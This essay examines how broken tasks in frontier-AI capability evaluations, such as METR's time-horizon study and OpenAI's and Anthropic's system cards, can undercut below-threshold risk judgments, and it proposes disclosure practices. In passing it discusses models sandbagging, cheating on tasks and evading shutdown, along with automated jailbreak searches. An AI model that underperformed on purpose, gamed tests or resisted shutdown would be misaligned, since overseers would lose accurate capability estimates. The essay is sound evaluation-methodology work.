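METR wanted to know whether this model, or successors that OpenAI might build over the next six months, could automate AI research or keep themselves running while evading shutdown. It measured the model's time horizon, checked whether the result fit the existing trend, projected the trend forward, and compared the projected ability with the ability each danger would require.

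The model attempted 170 tasks, including 90 from HCAST, AI research problems from RE-Bench, and some very short software tasks. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget so far. It estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The 80% time horizon was about half an hour.

METR then looked for reasons why these figures might be too low. The model seemed to do worse with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, so METR's scaffold was probably not holding it back. METR also searched 81 transcripts that showed the model's reasoning and found no deliberate underperformance, though it admits its evidence on this point is weak.

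Reviewers also read many of the failed runs to see whether broken tasks were limiting the score. Some failures looked genuine, but others looked spurious because the task assumed tools the agent lacked or had ambiguous instructions. When METR left out seven problematic tasks, the time horizon rose 28% to 3 hours 28 minutes. Those tasks were only 4% of the suite, but a time horizon of several hours depends on relatively few long tasks.

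GPT-5's time horizon also rose by about 28% without the seven tasks, so the defects had not made the new model look weaker relative to the old one. The time horizon of the composite agent, which is credited with the best result any agent achieved on each task, rose from about 10 hours to 15 hours 35 minutes.

METR kept its conclusion that the risk was low. It reasoned that the increase in the estimate was small compared with the confidence interval, and that removing other spurious failures would raise the estimate somewhat but not enough to matter. It also warned that the correction was biased, because reviewers had investigated only failed runs.

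Those runs came from an earlier version of the model. On 12 November, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the results for the final version. METR collected its main results after that warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later, which left little time to read the final version's failures.

Other parts of the assessment depend on statements from OpenAI that METR did not verify. OpenAI said that it had not suppressed relevant abilities, that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and that it knew of nothing that directly contradicted METR's core results. OpenAI also had the right to review the report and could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

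### How much of the safety margin the broken tasks used up

The effect of the seven tasks on the estimate should be compared with the gap between the model's projected ability and the highest level METR was willing to call safe, not with the confidence interval. Much of the interval's width reflects chance in which tasks the suite contains, whereas broken tasks always lower the estimate.

To project that ability, METR repeatedly resampled its data, each time estimating the model's current time horizon and the rate at which OpenAI's models were improving. It started the projected growth 60 days early, in case OpenAI had a similar model internally before release. METR used the 97.5th percentile of the results as its worst case, a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

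Other reasonable projections would give different figures, so METR based its argument on a limit of 20 hours. It considered even a model at that level too weak for either danger. Such a model would fail at least half the time on longer jobs, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. The first danger was a tenfold acceleration of AI research. This would probably require AI to do engineering work almost without supervision, because reviewing and correcting AI-written code can take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. The second danger, a system surviving while law enforcement tries to shut it down, would also require much greater reliability.

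METR did not publish a projection without the seven tasks, so the following calculation is not METR's. It assumes that correcting for defects multiplies every model's time horizon by the same factor, which leaves the growth rate unchanged and raises the projection by that factor. If true time horizons are 49% longer than the measured ones, the projection rises from 13 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours, which leaves no margin.

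| Correction | Factor | Projected worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 13 h 25 min |
| Same as for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without the seven tasks | 1.28 | 17 h 14 min |
| Enough to use up the margin | 1.49 | 20 h |
| Same as for the composite agent without the seven tasks | 1.56 | About 21 h |
| Seven tasks removed and cheating counted as success | 1.94 | About 26 h |

The conclusion still holds with the correction METR measured for this model, but the margin shrinks by more than half. The composite's correction may be a better guide to a future model, because the composite's time horizon is closer to the projected one. That correction puts the worst case almost exactly at the limit, allowing for rounding in METR's figure of 10 hours.

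The last row uses METR's most generous estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. METR wrote that this "still seems far from concerning". That is a fair description of the model it tested, but the upper end of the interval is already above METR's worst-case projection for the following April.

One weakness of the calculation is that it combines pessimistic assumptions, since 13 hours 25 minutes is already near the top of METR's range. Adding about seven months of growth to the central estimate of 5 hours 15 minutes gives less than 20 hours under both trends that METR considered: around 11 hours if time horizons double every seven months, or 18 hours if they double every four months.

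The 28% figure could also be too high or too low. If reviewers had read the passes, they might have found some that the model didn't deserve, and if they had read every failure, they might have found more broken tasks.

The correction probably differs between models. Early models failed long tasks whether or not the tasks worked, so removing the broken ones should change their time horizons less than later models'. If so, the trend is steeper than METR estimated. If the 28% understatement had built up steadily over two years, the worst case would be about 18.5 hours instead of 17 hours 14 minutes.

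Finally, METR described a time horizon of 20 hours as still below the point at which danger begins. METR also relied on its experience of what earlier models could do in practice, and the same tasks had probably understated those models' time horizons too. If so, any given time horizon is less alarming than METR thought, because earlier models had done little harm with longer time horizons than METR had measured.

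METR's judgment therefore looks sound for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but somewhat fragile for the models that might follow it. Rerunning the projection without the seven tasks would have shown how fragile it is. Later results don't settle the matter. In June 2026, METR's usual method gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, below the projected worst case, but METR (2026) did not consider that figure robust because the model cheated so often.

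### A test of AI research that OpenAI replaced

OpenAI disclosed a similar problem in less detail. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains why the company changed its tests for AI self-improvement, the risk category that covers automated AI research. Some problems in one older test, OPQA, were "not solvable under test conditions", which made its results harder to interpret. OpenAI dropped OPQA and judged, based on a revised set of tests, that all three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) were below the High threshold.

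The wording suggests that the problems had solutions, but that the model lacked something it needed to find them. OpenAI doesn't state how many problems were affected or give corrected scores for earlier models. It had judged every model it had released by then to be below High in this category, and OPQA had been one of the tests, so some of those judgments probably drew on failures that weren't evidence of the model's ability.

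The new tests indirectly support the old judgments. OpenAI also ran GPT-5.5 on these tests, and the model did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at debugging research experiments, speeding up the training of a small language model, and improving existing models through further training. If Sol is below High, GPT-5.5 very likely was too. This argument fails only if the new tests also contain many broken tasks.

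Some of these tests have good positive controls. In the training-speed test, the agent gets one graphics chip and a working training program, and is scored on the share of the original training time it saves while still reaching a target score. The best human solution saves 72.38%, so scores up to about that level are possible if the solution runs under the same conditions. For MLE-Bench Revised, a set of 72 machine-learning problems, OpenAI compares each answer with strong solutions that it generated using extra computing power, which show that the checker accepts good work.

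The controls for the debugging test are harder to assess. The test contains 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, and experienced researchers took hours or days to solve them. But the researchers may have been able to ask colleagues or look at records that the agent can't access, so some of the bugs could be unsolvable in the sandbox. This may be what went wrong with OPQA.

In another test, the agent has five hours and one chip to improve a small model. A score of 1 means matching a version that professional developers trained to follow instructions. Those developers may have used far more computing power, so a score of 1 might be impossible for anyone to reach in five hours. A threshold near the top of the scale would be hard to interpret without an example of someone reaching it.

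### Did any defect change a judgment?

The table pairs several disclosures by METR, OpenAI and Anthropic with the judgments they bear on. The disclosures concern broken tasks or tasks that evaluators couldn't run.

| Model | Defect or omission | Judgment about risk | Effect of the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Seven broken tasks in METR's suite | Low risk from automated AI research or independent survival | None, after METR rescored the model |
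| GPT-5.2-Codex | Six of 40 CVE-Bench challenges not run | Below High in cybersecurity | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Five of 40 Cybench challenges not run | Very capable at hacking | None, because it passed the other 35 |
| GPT-5.6 family | Unsolvable problems in OPQA | Below High in AI self-improvement | None, after OpenAI replaced the test |
| GPT-5.6 family | Six of 40 CVE-Bench challenges not run | High in cybersecurity | None, because it reached High anyway |
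| GPT-5.6 Sol | Some FrontierCyber challenges not run because devices were unavailable | Below Critical in cybersecurity | Unknown, but probably small |

Nobody reversed a judgment in these cases. This is weak evidence that the defects were harmless, because only METR published scores with and without the broken tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex is the most doubtful case, because it scored only about one challenge below GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI classified as High about two months later. By then, OpenAI had little reason to run the missing challenges on the older model.

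In September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, after discovering that it had configured the test wrongly. It recorded the change in a public log. HealthBench scores don't support a claim about any risk threshold, but a developer could record corrections to threshold tests in the same way.

In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in which models had misbehaved in cybersecurity evaluations, rather than to broken tasks.

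### Treating a model as dangerous when tests can't rule it out

Developers increasingly don't need to argue that their most capable models are unable to hack. OpenAI already treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity, so a faulty challenge can't cause it to miss that level of ability. Its tests for High still have known problems. For example, OpenAI ran version 1.0 of CVE-Bench, although version 2.0 fixes checks that gave agents credit for failed attacks.

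OpenAI's new set of CTFs carries a different risk, because selecting tasks that models usually fail also selects broken tasks. The models had passed nearly all the old challenges, so OpenAI chose 63 that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved. For example, if a collection of 600 challenges has 18 broken ones, and an evaluator keeps the 63 with the lowest success rates, the share of broken tasks could rise from 3% to 29%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on OpenAI's set, so at most about two of the 63 can be impossible. Before a model scored that well, low scores on this set would have been much harder to interpret.

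OpenAI still had to argue that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the Critical level. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on defended targets given only a general goal.

The main evidence came from VulnLMP, a test in which the model spends days looking for flaws in widely used software, including web browsers. Nobody knows beforehand whether the software contains a flaw that an attacker could exploit, so there is no reference solution. OpenAI tracks how far the model gets, from causing a crash to gaining some control over the program. GPT-5.6 Sol gained this control in some cases, including one where GPT-5.5 had only caused a crash. It never produced a complete attack of Critical severity, which OpenAI attributes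 mainly to poor judgment about which leads to pursue further.

That explanation is more convincing than a bare score of zero because the model's progress shows that the tools and targets worked, though not that a complete attack on those targets was possible. OpenAI also applied the result to Terra and Luna, since they are smaller and did worse on tests such as the CTFs. The claim that all three models were below Critical therefore depended heavily on one model's failures.

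A hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute raises a similar doubt. The Institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol ten attempts at "Doing Life", a simulated network attack with 23 steps. The model reached step 21 three times but never finished, and GPT-5.5 had reached the same step once. The last steps may have been too hard for both models, but these attempts don't show that those steps can be completed. Someone could check by starting an agent at step 21 with everything it needs.

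In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical ability in a newer model, based on test results and expert assessments. Under this kind of precautionary classification, a developer must prove that a model is safe before leaving out safeguards, so a failure that nobody can interpret keeps the safeguards in place. Spurious failures from broken tasks delay safeguards when the developer must first prove that the model is dangerous.

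OpenAI acknowledges that its precautionary safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol can obstruct legitimate users, and it lets those users retry a blocked request on a weaker model. It estimates that the safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones.

It also makes the safety case depend more on tests of the safeguards, which can be faulty too. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards on many topics. If the program that scores the attempts rejected real jailbreaks, the safeguards would look stronger than they are. A useful positive control would be to plant a known jailbreak and check that the search counts it.

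New hacking tests will also need such controls. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports that government agencies and companies began replacing older benchmarks in mid-2026. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. US agencies had until 1 August to establish a classified process for testing frontier models. Outsiders can't audit classified tasks, so the agencies would have to find any defects themselves.

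### Where developers still argue inability

In current system cards, developers accept or assume that a model has some capabilities and say that it lacks others. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI rated Astra High in AI self-improvement, but Sol below High.

| Model | Capabilities the developer accepts or assumes | Capabilities it says the model lacks |
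|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and AI self-improvement | Critical in biology and AI self-improvement |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology | Critical in biology, High in AI self-improvement |
| Claude Opus 5 | Help with known chemical and biological weapons | Help with novel weapons, automation of AI research |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Early-warning level in cybersecurity | Critical level in cybersecurity |

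OpenAI can check its claim about GPT-6.2 Sol by using Astra as a positive control. Any AI research task that Astra passed honestly in the same setup is solvable, so Sol's failures on those tasks are evidence about its abilities. OpenAI could report Sol's score on just those tasks. Tasks that neither model passed might still be broken, but they could no longer make Sol look weaker than it is.

Anthropic bases its conclusions partly on comparing its models with its own staff. It concluded that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers and did not cross the threshold for dramatically accelerating progress. People who work with a model every day can notice abilities that a broken benchmark misses, but they may misjudge how much the model helps them, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

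For Mythos 5, Anthropic also pointed out that the model's AI research abilities were on the expected trend, and that METR's testing led to the same conclusion. A trend is less useful near the ceiling set by broken tasks, because a model that had made an unusually large jump could still appear to be on trend. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Sonnet 5 first describes how the model affects the company's most recent risk report, and covers task-based tests in a later section.

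Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach its threshold for helping to create novel biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. As models get closer to the threshold, a few broken tasks are more likely to change the conclusion.

One of OpenAI's biology tests shows how an instruction can affect such a margin. The model receives five similar proteins and must predict which will bind to a target. Only one does, but OpenAI does not tell the model how many to expect. A task counts as passed if any of four attempts succeeds, and the indicative threshold is 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%.

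If a pass requires naming only the correct protein, someone who knew there was just one could choose at random and pass 59% of the tasks in four attempts. The models' scores are so far below this that they probably named several proteins or none. OpenAI included only one working protein in each task to reflect how rare working proteins are and to prevent simple shortcuts. The tasks aren't broken, since a model that could recognise the right protein would still pass. But the gap between 7.6% and 30% may reflect how many proteins the models expected to find more than how well they could compare them.

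Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2's scores on the tests for High biological capability had fallen slightly, and worries that the models might have recognised the tests and underperformed. Defective tasks could also explain why a stronger model scores lower than a weaker one, and reading the transcripts could help distinguish the two explanations.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, with an exploratory approach to misalignment. The company has since added "tracked capability levels" to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. These warning levels trigger assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' documents, reports in its summary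 *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level.

Developers can allow for some broken tasks by acting at a score lower than the one they consider dangerous. If a model becomes dangerous when it can pass 80% of working tasks, and the developer acts at a score of 60%, the developer would miss a dangerous model only if more than a quarter of the tasks were broken.

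An inability argument is more important for weaker models whose developers publish their weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) than for most other models. Anyone can download such a model, change its scaffold and train it further, and the developer can't withdraw it. Precautionary safeguards also offer less protection, because users can remove them. Meta's comparison of its Code World Model with similar models on Cybench is fairly robust to broken tasks, but it supports the claim that releasing the model adds little danger, not that the model is incapable of serious attacks.

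### What a below-threshold claim should disclose

Batalis recommends asking what any safety test measured and what claims that measurement supports. A developer should first identify which tests its judgment depends on, so that readers can answer these questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates tests used to assess each threshold from tests included for information. A broken task in the first group deserves more attention.

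The developer should then list the tasks it left out of those tests, explain why, and say whether it decided to leave them out before seeing the model's results. Reporting "34 of 40" is better than giving a percentage alone, but readers also need to know whether the missing six were unusually easy or hard. Irregular's results for GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber include the number of challenges it ran at each difficulty level. It ran only nine at the highest level, and the model solved none. Even if all nine were solvable, a model with a 28% chance of solving each would fail them all about 5% of the time.

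For the remaining tasks, readers need to know which have a positive control, who or what solved them, and whether they were solved in the same sandbox the agent used. Even if a task is too sensitive to publish, the developer can report how many failures were on tasks that nobody has solved.

A risk report should also give the score under the highest defect rate that the evidence allows. Suppose a suite has 40 tasks and the threshold is 80%. Four tasks won't run, and the model passes 24 of the other 36. Reviewers examine the 12 failed tasks and find that three are broken and six work, but they can't tell whether the other three are broken.

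| How the evaluator treats the tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| Count all 36 that ran | 24 of 36 (67%) |
| Leave out the three broken tasks | 24 of 33 (73%) |
| Leave out the three uncertain tasks as well | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Also assume passes on the four that wouldn't run | 28 of 34 (82%) |

The recorded score is 13 points below the threshold, but the claim that the model is below the threshold depends on the three uncertain tasks. If someone shows that those tasks work, the highest possible score falls to 28 out of 37, or 76%, which is still below the threshold. Reviewers can use the published range to see where another day of work would be most useful. These figures assume that the 24 passes are valid, so the developer should also state how many of them have been checked.

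Evaluators should calculate the margin from the corrected scores. When a judgment covers future models, as METR's did, they should also repeat the forecast without the broken tasks, because an error that is small for today's model can equal much of the margin six months later.

If a developer finds broken tasks after release, it should publish the corrected score and state whether its original judgment still holds. For OPQA, OpenAI could do this by reporting how many problems were unsolvable and how the earlier models scored on the rest.
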